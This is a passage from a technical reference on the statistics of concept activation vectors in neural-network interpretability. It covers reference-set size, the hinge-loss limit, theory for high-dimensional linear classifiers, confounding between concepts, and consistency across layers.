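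The factor λ/n plays the same role as the ridge penalty ρ in the analysis of classifier bias, where a larger ρ turned the weights towards v. If the analyst keeps λ fixed and adds concept examples, λ/n shrinks and the bias grows. In the earlier case with two units, the bias was 18.4° without a penalty. If the reference covariance equals the noise covariance and λ = 50, the bias is 11.3° with 50 concept examples and 17.4° with 500. The sampling error falls at the same time, so the CAV may still improve overall, but an analyst who wants to keep the bias constant has to raise λ in proportion to n.

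### How large the reference set has to be

A rate of 1/N is of little use if the constant in front is enormous. For a single unit with Gaussian references of variance 1, and no penalty, Goldman and Zhang find that the variance of the weight is approximately

e^(D²) · (D² + 1) / N

where D is the distance between x̄ and the reference mean. To bring the standard deviation down to 0.1, this formula requires about 540 references when D = 1, 27,000 when D = 2 and 8 million when D = 3. Goldman and Zhang give a rougher figure of 100 million for the last case and call it infeasible in many applications. Their simulations also show the approximation getting worse as D grows.

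Distances are larger in many dimensions, because the noise in x̄ adds to them. Working out Wenkmann and Garreau's covariance matrix C for Gaussian references with variance 1 in all d directions gives a total variance of about

e^(‖β∞‖²) · (d + ‖β∞‖²) / ((1 + λ/n)² · N)

In the 768-dimensional example with λ = 1, ‖β∞‖² is about 23.4. At N = 300 the formula gives a total variance of 37 billion, which can't be right because the penalty alone keeps the squared length of the weights below 290. The theorem is true, but its approximation only becomes accurate for far larger reference sets. The predicted error becomes shorter than β∞ only at about half a trillion references.

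The difference of means does not have this problem. With the concept set fixed, its total variance is exactly tr(Σ₀)/N for every N. This is the reference term of the earlier error formula, and it equals 2.6 in the example at N = 300.

### A limit that forgets the concept

The standard TCAV software trains a support vector machine by default, so Wenkmann and Garreau also prove a theorem for its loss function, the hinge loss. The objective is now an average over all N + n examples plus the penalty. As N grows, the concept examples make up a vanishing share of that average. The limiting objective, which the ICML version still prints in this form, is

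E[max(0, 1 + β·z + α)] + (λ/2)‖β‖²

It has no term for the concept examples. The consequences depend on the intercept, and Wenkmann and Garreau do not work them out.

If the intercept is free, the minimum is zero, and the classifier reaches it with β = 0 and any α of −1 or less. It then labels every picture concept-free, and the CAV shrinks to the zero vector, which has no direction. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that β∞·z has a continuous density near −1, and here β∞·z is always zero.

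The theorem's formulas for the covariance leave out the intercept, which corresponds to fixing α at 0. The minimiser then satisfies

λβ∞ = −E[z · 1(β∞·z > −1)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the activations are bounded and the penalty is strong enough, the condition holds for every reference and β∞ = −μ₀/λ. The CAV points directly away from the average reference activation. If that average is zero, the CAV is again the zero vector. "Striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" all get the same limit, since no concept example appears in the equation.

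In this extreme case, the CAV becomes stable without getting close to the concept direction. Its variance goes to zero as repeated runs converge on a vector unrelated to the concept. Total variance is also an imperfect measure of stability, because it can fall as the CAV shrinks even if the angles between runs stay the same.

The result describes what happens as the number of references grows without bound, so a support vector machine trained on 50 concept pictures and 300 references may still find a useful direction. Logistic regression avoids the problem in the main theorem because its objective sums the losses, so the concept examples keep their full weight against the penalty however many references there are.

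### Weighting the two groups equally

Averaging the hinge loss separately over each group fixes the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau use this version for concept activation regions, which replace the flat boundary with a curved one. The objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − β·Φ(xᵢ)) + (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, 1 + β·Φ(zⱼ)) + (λ/2)‖β‖²

where Φ maps activations into a space in which the boundary is flat. If Φ leaves the activations unchanged, β is an ordinary CAV. If no vector Φ(h) is longer than K, then

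total variance of β ≤ 2K² / (λ²N)

This holds for every N, not only in the limit, and the proof is short. Swapping one reference for another changes the objective by a term of size 1/N, and the penalty makes the objective curved enough that the minimiser moves by at most 2K/(λN). The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance by half the sum of the expected squared movements over all N references:

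½ · N · (2K/(λN))² = 2K²/(λ²N)

One special case shows how loose the bound is. For an ordinary CAV with λ above 2K², every example falls inside the margin and the minimiser is exactly the difference of means divided by λ. Its true variance is tr(Σ₀)/(λ²N). With K = 30 and a total reference variance of 768, the bound is 2.3 times too large, which is reasonable given how little it assumes.

The concept examples keep half the weight, so the CAV's limit now depends on them. But the bound applies only to the CAV's spread around its own average. In the special case, that average is (x̄ − μ₀)/λ, which contains all the error from the choice and number of concept examples.

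### What the experiments measured

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rate on images, tables, text and combined image-text models. The networks included ResNet50, a small income classifier, a BERT sentiment classifier and CLIP, and the concepts included "striped", "male" and "positive adjectives". For each setting, they varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each N with new references for each CAV, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted a/N + b to the total variance.

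If the 1/N rate held exactly, b would be zero and the variance would fall by 97% between N = 10 and N = 300. The table gives some of Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves, and the last three columns are calculated from those curves. The ResNet50, BERT and CLIP rows are each for the earlier of the two layers they report for that network.

| Network and method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Fall |
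|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| ResNet50, hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |
| ResNet50, difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 95% |
| BERT, logistic regression | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 74% |
| BERT, hinge loss | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 54% |
| BERT, difference of means | 2.42/N + 0.000 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 97% |
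| CLIP, logistic regression | 6.72/N + 0.079 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 87% |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variance falls approximately as 1/N for every method. The difference-of-means results support this well. For the hinge loss, the conclusion overstates the fall, since using thirty times as many references removed only about a third to a half of the variance in these two networks. For logistic regression on ResNet50, the constant b makes up 80% of the fitted variance at N = 300, so doubling N again would reduce the variance only slightly if the curve continued.

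The source of the constant is unclear. It appears even for the difference of means in one of the tabular settings, where the exact formula has no constant term. Scaling each CAV to unit length could explain it, because the variance of unit vectors can't exceed 1 and the curve then flattens at small N. For the hinge loss, randomness in training could also be the source. However, changing the optimiser's starting point made little difference in the tabular experiments, and stronger penalties reduced the variance.

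The references in these experiments were drawn with replacement from a fixed pool of 1,000 to 50,000 examples. The variance therefore measures how much CAVs would differ between analysts who share a pool. If the pool is unrepresentative, all of their CAVs converge to the same wrong limit, and the measured variance does not reflect this error.

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept examples instead. As they drew larger subsets from the same concept pool, the variance of the CAV and of the concept sensitivities generally fell in all four kinds of data. This experiment measures the part of the sampling error that the main theorem leaves out, but probably underestimates it. If each subset contains no repeats, subsets of 60 from a pool of 120 overlap so much that the variance of their means is only half that of 60 fresh examples, and it reaches zero when the subset is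 the whole pool. They also warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept poorly.

Their practical advice for a stable direction is to use the difference of means with as many references as the computing budget allows. This is good advice for reducing the part of the sampling error that comes from the references.

Wenkmann and Garreau have no ground truth, so they can't say which method works best, but they report that different methods produced very similar CAVs, which converged towards comparable estimates. The formula for β∞ gives no general reason to expect this, although a strong penalty could explain it. All the methods use the same concept pictures, so their agreement can't reveal an error in x̄.

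## What the theory of linear classifiers adds

A proof of a bound for a filter-CAV can draw on the large statistical literature on estimating the weights of linear classifiers. Most theorems in that literature take the true weights to be the ones that determine the label probabilities. In the additive model with Gaussian noise, those weights are Σ⁻¹v, so a bound on the distance to v requires a further step.

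The test case in this section is a typical CAV with 50 concept and 50 reference examples in 768 dimensions. Where a calculation needs a signal and noise, v has length 3 and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, as in the earlier example. The total number of examples is m = n + N.

### Why a hundred examples are always separable

With 100 activations in 768 dimensions, a plane can separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Solving w·a = 1 for every concept example and w·a = −1 for every reference example gives one such plane. These are 100 linear equations in 768 unknowns, which have a solution whenever the activations are linearly independent.

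A CAV can also classify every training example correctly while pointing away from the concept. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, but only some of them work well on new data. In the 768-dimensional example, with activations measured from the midpoint between the groups, the part of v perpendicular to all 100 activations is typically about 0.82 times as long as v. Subtracting a large multiple of this part from a separating w leaves the training scores unchanged but can turn w until it is almost 145° from v.

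Unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution when the groups are separable, because doubling a separating w always raises the likelihood. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives how many examples are needed for a finite solution to exist, assuming Gaussian inputs and letting d and m grow together. If the labels are random and balanced, the groups stop being separable once d/m falls below 1/2, which takes about 1,536 examples in 768 dimensions.

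A real signal makes separation easier, so the threshold on d/m falls. For balanced groups it is

min over t of E[ max(0, tV − Z)² ]

where V is an example's score along the true direction, with its sign reversed for references, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. Adapting this formula to the two Gaussian groups of the example gives a threshold of 0.13, so the groups stay separable until there are about 5,900 examples. Unequal groups lower the threshold too. With random labels and nine references for every concept example, it is 0.255 instead of 0.5. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical inputs, whose density is constant on ellipsoids, and to other models of binary labels.

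### What the optimiser selects

When infinitely many directions fit perfectly, the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) identify it for gradient descent in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If the data is separable and the step size is small enough, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

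The limit does not depend on the starting point, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out, but training approaches it very slowly. The distance to the limit shrinks as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t, so it can look converged while the direction is still changing.

If training begins at w = 0 with equal groups and no intercept, the first gradient step is proportional to the difference of means, which is itself one kind of CAV. Gradient descent then moves towards another kind, so the result depends on when training stops. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can have a different limit, that adding an intercept as an extra input changes which margin training maximises, and that a fixed penalty generally leads to some other direction. With a fixed penalty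 like the one Wenkmann and Garreau use, the solution is unique even for separable data.

None of this determines how far the maximum-margin direction is from the true one. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) answer that question in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* for Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on a single linear score. As d and m grow in a fixed ratio, the margin and the test error converge to values given by exact formulas, which match simulations with a few hundred examples and dimensions. When the inputs have the same variance in all directions, the formula for the error contains the cosine between the fitted and true weights.

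The table adapts their equations to the two-group example. These figures are calculated for this reference and do not appear in the paper.

| Examples per group | Alignment of the difference of means | Alignment of the maximum-margin direction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

With 50 examples per group, the two CAVs are about equally poor. With 1,000, training to convergence gives a CAV 45° from v, while the difference of means, where gradient descent began, is 22° from v. The noise is equal in all directions, so the classifier has no bias and all of the error comes from sampling. The maximum-margin direction does worse because it depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary.

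The last column shows that a wide margin is not evidence of a good direction. In this example the margin shrinks as the alignment improves, because a plane can be placed farther from the examples when there are few of them. Montanari and colleagues observe the same pattern in their model. They also find that a standard margin-based bound on test error never falls below 1 there, so it is useless in that setting.

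### When examples outnumber dimensions

Collecting more examples than dimensions doesn't immediately make logistic regression accurate. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) study unpenalised logistic regression when the groups overlap and d is a fixed fraction of m. They find that the fitted weights behave like

α·(true weights) + independent noise of standard deviation σ in each entry

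with α above 1. Both numbers depend only on d/m and on the signal strength γ, which is the standard deviation of the true score w·a.

In one setting they use 4,000 examples, 800 dimensions and γ² = 5. Here α is 1.499, so the fitted weights are about 50% too large, and σ is 4.74, where classical theory predicts 2.66. The excess length doesn't matter for a CAV, because a factor α on the whole vector leaves its direction alone. The noise does matter. Sur and Candès do not report angles, but their result implies

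alignment = αγ / √(α²γ² + σ²d/m)

which is 0.845, or 32°, in this setting. Using the classical values instead (α = 1 and σ = 2.66) would give 28°. With ten examples per dimension, the theory's values are α = 1.168 and σ = 3.347, and the angle is still 22°.

An analyst needs γ to use these formulas. Sur and Candès propose estimating it by finding the ratio of dimensions to examples at which the data becomes separable and then reading γ off the theoretical boundary. This works only if the data isn't separable to begin with, so it can't be used for a typical CAV, whose training data is separable. Schnoor and colleagues use a related theory to predict the accuracy of ridge-regression CAVs, but that theory also formally assumes more examples than dimensions.

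Discriminant analysis has the same difficulty in a more visible form. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the sample covariance matrix. With 100 examples that matrix has at least 670 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. With more examples than dimensions the inverse exists but is noisy. If the true noise is equal in all directions, standard results on random covariance matrices imply that

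alignment ≈ √(1 − d/m) · (alignment of the difference of means)

With 1,000 examples per group, the factor is 0.78 and the alignment falls from 0.92 to 0.73. The drop comes from estimating a matrix that the analyst didn't need in this example. If the noise were very unequal and the target were Σ⁻¹v, the benefit of estimating the matrix could outweigh the error it adds.

### Bounds for a fixed number of examples

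The results so far describe limits in which d and m grow together. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, give bounds for a particular d and m. They assume standard normal inputs and labels that follow a logistic model with signal strength γ. Let ε be the distance between the estimated and true weights after scaling both to length 1, so that an angle of 20° corresponds to ε = 0.35. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is

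- d/(γ²ε²) when the signal is weak (γ below about 1)
- d/(γε²) when it is moderate
- d/ε when it is strong (γ above about 1/ε).

Halving the error thus takes four times as many examples when labels are noisy, but only twice as many when the score almost determines the label. When the signal is weak, simply averaging the inputs after multiplying each by its label of +1 or −1 is optimal up to a constant factor. If the two groups are the same size, this average is half the difference between their means.

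Hsu and Mazumdar's lower bound has explicit constants. It implies that with 100 examples in 768 dimensions and γ = 1, no method can keep the expected ε below 0.41, or about 23°, for every true direction. With γ = 3, the bound is 0.19, or about 11°. Typical errors would be much larger than these bounds. With γ = 1, the averaging method would typically have an alignment of only about 0.15 with the true direction, which is an angle of 82°. The upper bounds contain unspecified constants, so they show how the error scales but don't give a guaranteed angle.

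Plan and Vershynin (2012) prove a bound with fewer unknown constants in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*. Their method chooses the vector x that maximises

Σ yᵢ (aᵢ·x), with yᵢ = +1 or −1

within a set of allowed vectors. If every vector of length 1 or less is allowed and the groups are equal, the answer is the difference of means scaled to length 1. The method is therefore a difference of means with prior knowledge added, such as the knowledge that only s entries of the true vector are nonzero.

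The inputs again have to be standard normal, but the probability of a positive label can be almost any function of the true score. The only requirement is that λ, the average product of label and score, is positive. This allows for labelling mistakes, since flipping 10% of the labels at random only multiplies λ by 0.8. With probability at least 1 − 4exp(−2b²),

ε² ≤ 8(W + b) / (λ√m)

where W measures the size of the allowed set and is of order √(s·log(2d/s)) for sparse vectors.

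Suppose s = 10, λ has its largest possible value of 0.80, and the unspecified constant in W is 1. With 100 examples, the 95% bound on ε² is 8.6, which is useless because the squared distance between two unit vectors is never more than 4. Reducing the bound to 0.1, which corresponds to an alignment of about 0.95, takes roughly 740,000 examples. The method can do far better than this, since setting small entries to zero in the earlier sparse example raised the alignment to about 0.9 with only 100 examples. Much of the bound's weakness therefore comes from the proof, which was not the case for the difference of means without sparsity.

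### When the model of the labels is wrong

Logistic regression assumes a particular curve for how the probability of "striped" rises with the score, but a network's activations need not follow it. A classical result by Brillinger, extended by Li and Duan, shows that the regression can still recover the correct direction when the assumed curve is wrong.

The best weights are a multiple of w*, whether the loss is logistic, hinge or squared error, if two conditions hold. The label must depend on the activation a only through w*·a, and the average activation among inputs with a given value of w*·a must be a linear function of that value. Elliptical distributions meet the second condition. Under that condition, replacing the score w·a, for any candidate weights w, with its average over all inputs with the same w*·a gives a multiple of w*·a plus a constant. This replacement can't increase the expected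 value of a convex loss, because the label depends on the activation only through w*·a.

The multiple can be zero. For example, if the concept "extreme brightness" covers both very dark and very light pictures, the label depends on w*·a, but no linear classifier finds the direction. A penalty can also invalidate the result, because the multiple of w* may be longer than the weights it replaces.

Two Gaussian groups with the same covariance satisfy the linearity condition with w* = Σ⁻¹v, even though their mixture isn't elliptical. The condition is harder to justify for activations after a ReLU, because the cut-off at zero can make the average activation a nonlinear function of the score. Different losses may then converge to different directions even with unlimited data. An analyst with many examples can compare the weights from two losses, and a large angle between them would be a warning.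 Both could be converging to Σ⁻¹v, though, so a small angle would not show that either is close to v.

### A composite bound

The table compares what each theorem requires and what it delivers.

| Result | Inputs | Direction recovered | How the error behaves | Quantities the analyst doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues | Any separable data | Maximum-margin direction of the sample | Shrinks as 1/log t with training steps | Angle between that direction and the truth |
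| Montanari and colleagues | Gaussian, d/m fixed | True weights | Settles at a value set by d/m | Covariance, and how labels depend on the score |
| Sur and Candès | Gaussian, d/m fixed, groups overlap | True weights | Settles at a value set by d/m | Signal strength |
| Hsu and Mazumdar | Standard normal | True weights | Shrinks as √(d/m), or d/m for a strong signal | Signal strength and a universal constant |
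| Plan and Vershynin | Standard normal | True weights, if sparse | Squared distance shrinks as 1/√m | Sparsity, λ and the constant in W |

Any bound on the distance to the population weights becomes a bound on the distance to v through the triangle inequality:

angle(c, v) ≤ angle(c, w∞) + angle(w∞, v)

Here w∞ is the weight vector that the same training method would reach with unlimited examples. The first term is sampling error, and the second is the bias that the Kantorovich inequality bounds.

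A penalty makes it possible to bound both terms without requiring more examples than dimensions. The following derivation uses standard tools and was made for this reference. Assume the additive model with Gaussian noise and equal groups, and measure activations from the midpoint between the population means. Let z be the activation of a concept example or minus the activation of a reference example. Penalised logistic regression minimises

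(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²

The penalty gives this function a curvature of at least ρ in every direction, so its minimiser c satisfies

‖c − w∞‖ ≤ ‖g‖/ρ

where g is the gradient of the sample objective at w∞. The gradient is an average of m independent vectors with mean zero, so its typical length falls as 1/√m. The arcsine rule turns this into an angle.

For the bias, Gaussian integration by parts shows that w∞ points along (Σ + ρ′I)⁻¹v for some ρ′ of at least 4ρ. Combining the two terms gives

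angle(c, v) ≤ arcsin( ‖g‖ / (ρ‖w∞‖) ) + arcsin( (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂ + 8ρ) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the largest and smallest noise variances, and ‖g‖ has to be smaller than ρ‖w∞‖.

Suppose the total noise variance is 768, no direction has a variance above 4, v has length 3 and ρ = 4. With 3,160 examples, the typical length of g is about 0.22 and ρ‖w∞‖ is at least about 0.52. The first term is then about 25° and the second is at most 6°, so their sum is at most about 31°. With 100 examples, the typical length of g is 1.24 and the bound does not apply. It begins to apply at around 570 examples.

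These figures use the typical length of g. For a guarantee with 95% probability, using Markov's inequality multiplies that length by √20, so guaranteeing the same 31° would take about 63,000 examples. A sharper tail inequality would reduce this number. Adding the angles also overstates the combined error, because a random error in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a fixed bias. The cosines then multiply, so errors of 25° and 6° combine to about 26°.

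Some of the quantities in the bound can be estimated. The training activations limit the length of g, and the same geometry that gives the arcsine rule lets the analyst replace the unknown ‖w∞‖ with the observed ‖c‖. The noise variances are harder to estimate. With 100 examples and noise of variance 1 in all 768 directions, the largest sample variance is about 14 and most of the others are exactly zero, so the sample spectrum is extremely uneven even though the true one is flat. An overestimate of s₁ is safe, because the bound needs only an upper limit on it. But the sample can also underestimate s₁, because a distractor that appears in one picture out of a thousand can have a large variance and still be missing from the sample.

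Like the bounds for the difference of means, the composite bound assumes that the distractors have the same average in both groups.

### Why control tasks do not measure direction

The best-known check on the quality of language model probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). It tests whether a probe reads a property from the activations or memorises which words have it. A control task gives each word the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

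With images, an analyst could give each photograph a random label that all its crops share. If a probe predicts these labels well on new crops of the same photographs, it is recognising individual photographs, and its accuracy on the concept deserves less trust.

High selectivity still doesn't limit the angle to v. In the toy layer with stripes and brightness, the best classifier makes no mistakes on stripes, while its accuracy would be near 50% if it were trained on random labels for many photographs. Its selectivity is about as high as it can be with balanced labels, yet its weights are 45° from v. A correlated distractor can even raise selectivity. If the striped photographs were all taken in sunlight, a probe could do well on the real task by detecting sunlight, which wouldn't help it on the control task.

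Random labels are more informative about direction when the analyst looks at the length of the difference of means instead of accuracy. Shuffling the labels removes the concept from the difference and leaves nearly all the sampling noise. In the 768-dimensional example with 50 examples per group, the squared length is typically 39.7 with the real labels and 30.8 with shuffled ones, which gives an estimated alignment of

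√(1 − 30.8/39.7) ≈ 0.47

The correct value is 0.48. This shuffling test needs no covariance matrix and works when there are fewer examples than dimensions, but it estimates only the sampling error.

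## Errors that more examples do not remove

The bounds so far on the distance to v all assume that the distractors have the same average in the concept set and the reference set. Real collections often violate this assumption, which biases the CAV. For example, striped things are often clothes, so photographs of striped things may contain more people than random photographs do.

### The confounding floor

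Suppose that a second concept, sunlight, shifts activations by a vector u, and that its effect adds to the effect of stripes. A share p₂ of the concept population is sunlit, and a share p₁ of the reference population. With ρ = p₂ − p₁, the difference of means converges to

(b + v + p₂u) − (b + p₁u) = v + ρu

If u is perpendicular to v and equally long, the angle between this limit and v is arctan ρ. An imbalance of ρ = 0.3 therefore leaves an error of 16.7° at any sample size, and ρ = 0.5 leaves 26.6°. This remaining angle is the confounding floor. The derivation was made for this reference and uses only the expected value of a difference of means.

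More generally, let u be r times as long as v and let φ be the angle between them. Then

tan(floor) = ρr·sin φ / (1 + ρr·cos φ)

as long as ρr is below 1. For a given ρr, the largest possible floor is arcsin(ρr), which occurs when u points partly against v.

With several confounders, the limit is v + ρ₁u₁ + … + ρₖuₖ. If all the directions are perpendicular, the tangent of the floor is √(ρ₁² + … + ρₖ²). Ten equally strong confounders with an imbalance of 0.1 each give a floor of 17.5°, compared with 5.7° for one alone. If all ten shift activations in the same direction, as various signs of being outdoors might, the floor is 45°.

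With small samples, the error that more examples do not remove can be hard to notice. In the 768-dimensional example, a perpendicular confounder of the same length as v, with ρ = 0.3, lowers the typical alignment from 0.48 to 0.47 with 50 examples per group, and from 0.95 to 0.91 with 1,580. The sampling error and the confounder's error are equally large at about 1,900 examples per group. Beyond that, more examples mostly make the CAV more stable around the wrong direction.

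A classifier gives a different direction from the difference of means, because sunlight also varies within each group and the classifier treats that variation as noise. Suppose that v and u are perpendicular and both have length 3, the other noise has variance 1 in every direction, and 75% of the striped pictures and 25% of the references are sunlit. The difference of means is then 26.6° from v, while the weights of a least-squares classifier are only 10.5° from it. But if u is at 60° to v and half the pictures in each set are sunlit, the difference of means has no bias and the classifier is 20° off. Neither method works at ρ = 1, where every striped picture is sunlit and no reference is.

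### The same concept from two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of images matters in practice. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, once from the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once from the 10,103 images of Pascal. Each CAV was the weight vector of a penalised logistic regression on the activations of the penultimate layer.

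Both versions classified held-out images from their own dataset well. Their mean AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, was 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the mean cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was only 0.087. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of 0.267, and the pair for "rock" had one of −0.024.

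These cosines imply a lower bound on the error that doesn't depend on how we define v, provided that both CAVs have the same target. If two CAVs are 85° apart, at least one of them is 42.5° or more from v, by the triangle inequality. Even for "ceiling", at least one CAV is 37° or more from v.

Confounding is only one possible cause of the difference between the Pascal and ADE20k CAVs. The CAVs are filters, so they also depend on each dataset's covariance. Some may also differ because they have few training examples, since a concept present in 1% of Pascal's images has only about 60. But the datasets do differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

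### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues controlled such associations with Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that each contain four shapes of varying colour and texture. They trained three networks, one on a version with every combination, one on a version where only triangles could be red, and one on a version where red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose across these versions, and in the last it approached the cosine between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

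This affected TCAV scores. In the second version, "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network relied on red. But the association was in both the training data and the concept sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the entanglement came from each.

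They also found negative cosines between colour CAVs, which were weaker when the dataset had more colours. The reference set alone could produce this pattern. If the network stores k equally common colours in perpendicular directions of equal length, the difference of means for red is the red direction minus the average of all k colour directions. The cosine between two such CAVs is then −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. With three colours, the CAV is 35° from the red direction. This is an error if v is defined as the red direction, but not if v is defined as the average shift from another colour to red, which the CAV matches exactly.

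Natural images show similar associations. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures showed a path or road. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that attributes that often occur together in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, had similar pattern-CAVs, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones".

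### How the reference set changes the meaning

In their melanoma experiment, Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for clinical concepts from 70 pictures per concept. With random references, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Reference pictures labelled "absent" for the relevant feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but also made the CAVs for opposite concepts unusually similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with those for every other concept.

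Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared reference set. The confounding formula may explain why. Every picture of regular structures shows vascular structures and no "absent" picture does, so the presence of these structures is a confounder with ρ = 1. The CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" then both include "vascular structures present". To isolate regularity, the analyst would have to compare the regular pictures with the irregular ones. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither reference set gave medical CAVs with meaningful TCAV scores.

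Schnoor and colleagues considered the worst case, in which someone deliberately manipulates the CAV. Their attack works on activations and searches for a vector that makes the concept sensitivities of chosen classes positive or negative, as the attacker wishes. They demonstrated it on three classes in a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and the histograms of the sensitivities changed with the signs they chose. They did not show that an attacker could do the same with ordinary reference pictures.

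An analyst who can freely choose the reference mean can make a difference of means point in any direction. A guarantee is therefore credible only if the analyst fixes the rule for selecting references before seeing any results.

### Image position and layer

In a convolutional layer, each unit responds to one region of the picture, so stripes on the left and stripes on the right can activate different units. Suppose that left and right stripes shift the activations by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, and that the target is the average of the two shifts. If a share q of the concept pictures have stripes on the left and the rest have them on the right, the tangent of the angle between the CAV and the target is |2q − 1|. This angle is 31° when q = 0.8 and 45° when q = 1.

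A CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by measuring the length of the CAV's entries at each image position. When they restricted a concept to one side of the images, the entries for the other side were close to zero. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, but the CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. Even without the restriction, the entries of individual CAVs were larger at some positions than at others, but these differences averaged out over 30 reference sets. They are sampling error, whereas restricting the concept's position causes a bias that more examples with the same restriction would not remove.

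Flipping the pictures at random balances left against right and top against bottom. In the melanoma experiment, this made the CAV for "dark borders" more accurate, but it remained stronger at the top of the image. The network itself may therefore represent the borders unevenly.

The choice of layer raises a different problem, because each layer has its own v. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the second at a later one, for every input. With f as the function computed between the layers, the condition is

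f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a

They prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function with period v₁. A ReLU does not have this form. In ResNet50, even a vector that they optimised in a later layer to match the earlier layer's CAV for "striped" left a nonzero error.

This condition is stricter than TCAV requires, because TCAV depends only on small changes in the activations. By the chain rule, a small change along v₁ has the same effect on the class score as a change along J(x)v₁ at the later layer, where J(x) is the derivative of f for input x. The matching direction can vary between inputs, so a single CAV at the later layer can't always reproduce it.

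To measure the practical effect, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how consistently a concept's TCAV scores fell on the same side of the random baseline across layers. This consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 23% of the consistency scores on Elements and 14% on the ImageNet selection were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. A bound on the angle at one layer therefore does not apply to the CAV at another.

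### Assumptions that limit the error

The most direct assumption is a limit on ρ. If the analyst can name a confounder, labelling every example for it gives the exact imbalance in the sets. If the analyst labels only 50 pictures from each of two large sets, and about half are sunlit, the estimated ρ has a standard error of 0.1. Even if the two samples show no difference, ρ could plausibly be 0.2, which corresponds to a floor of 11° for an equally strong perpendicular confounder.

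The analyst can also balance the sets, or compute the difference of means separately for sunlit and indoor pictures and average the two results. This removes the confounder if its effect is additive, but it can waste examples. For instance, 45 sunlit and 5 indoor striped pictures give the average only as much precision as 18 striped pictures split evenly would. Edited pairs avoid the problem as long as the edit changes only the concept.

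An analyst who has a list of competing concepts can regress the activations on all the labels at once. If the labels of two concepts have correlation R, the variance of the estimated v is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. This factor is 1.1 at R = 0.3 and 8.6 at R = 0.94, so strongly correlated concepts need many more examples.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, dividing the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the outcome and assigning shared variance to the strongest contributor. The researchers tested this method on a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not contain a certain artificial microscope mark. They used auditing datasets in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. On all of them, the method attributed less than 1% of the total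 importance in the last two layers to the mark. A linear probe attributed up to 12% to it, and this share rose with the correlation.

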